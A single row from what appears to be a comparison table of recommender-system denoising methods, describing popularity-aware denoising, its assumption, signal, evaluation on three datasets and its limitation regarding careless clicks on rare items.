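| Popularity-aware denoising | Errors are more common on popular items | Item popularity | Three recommendation datasets | Careless clicks on rare items |
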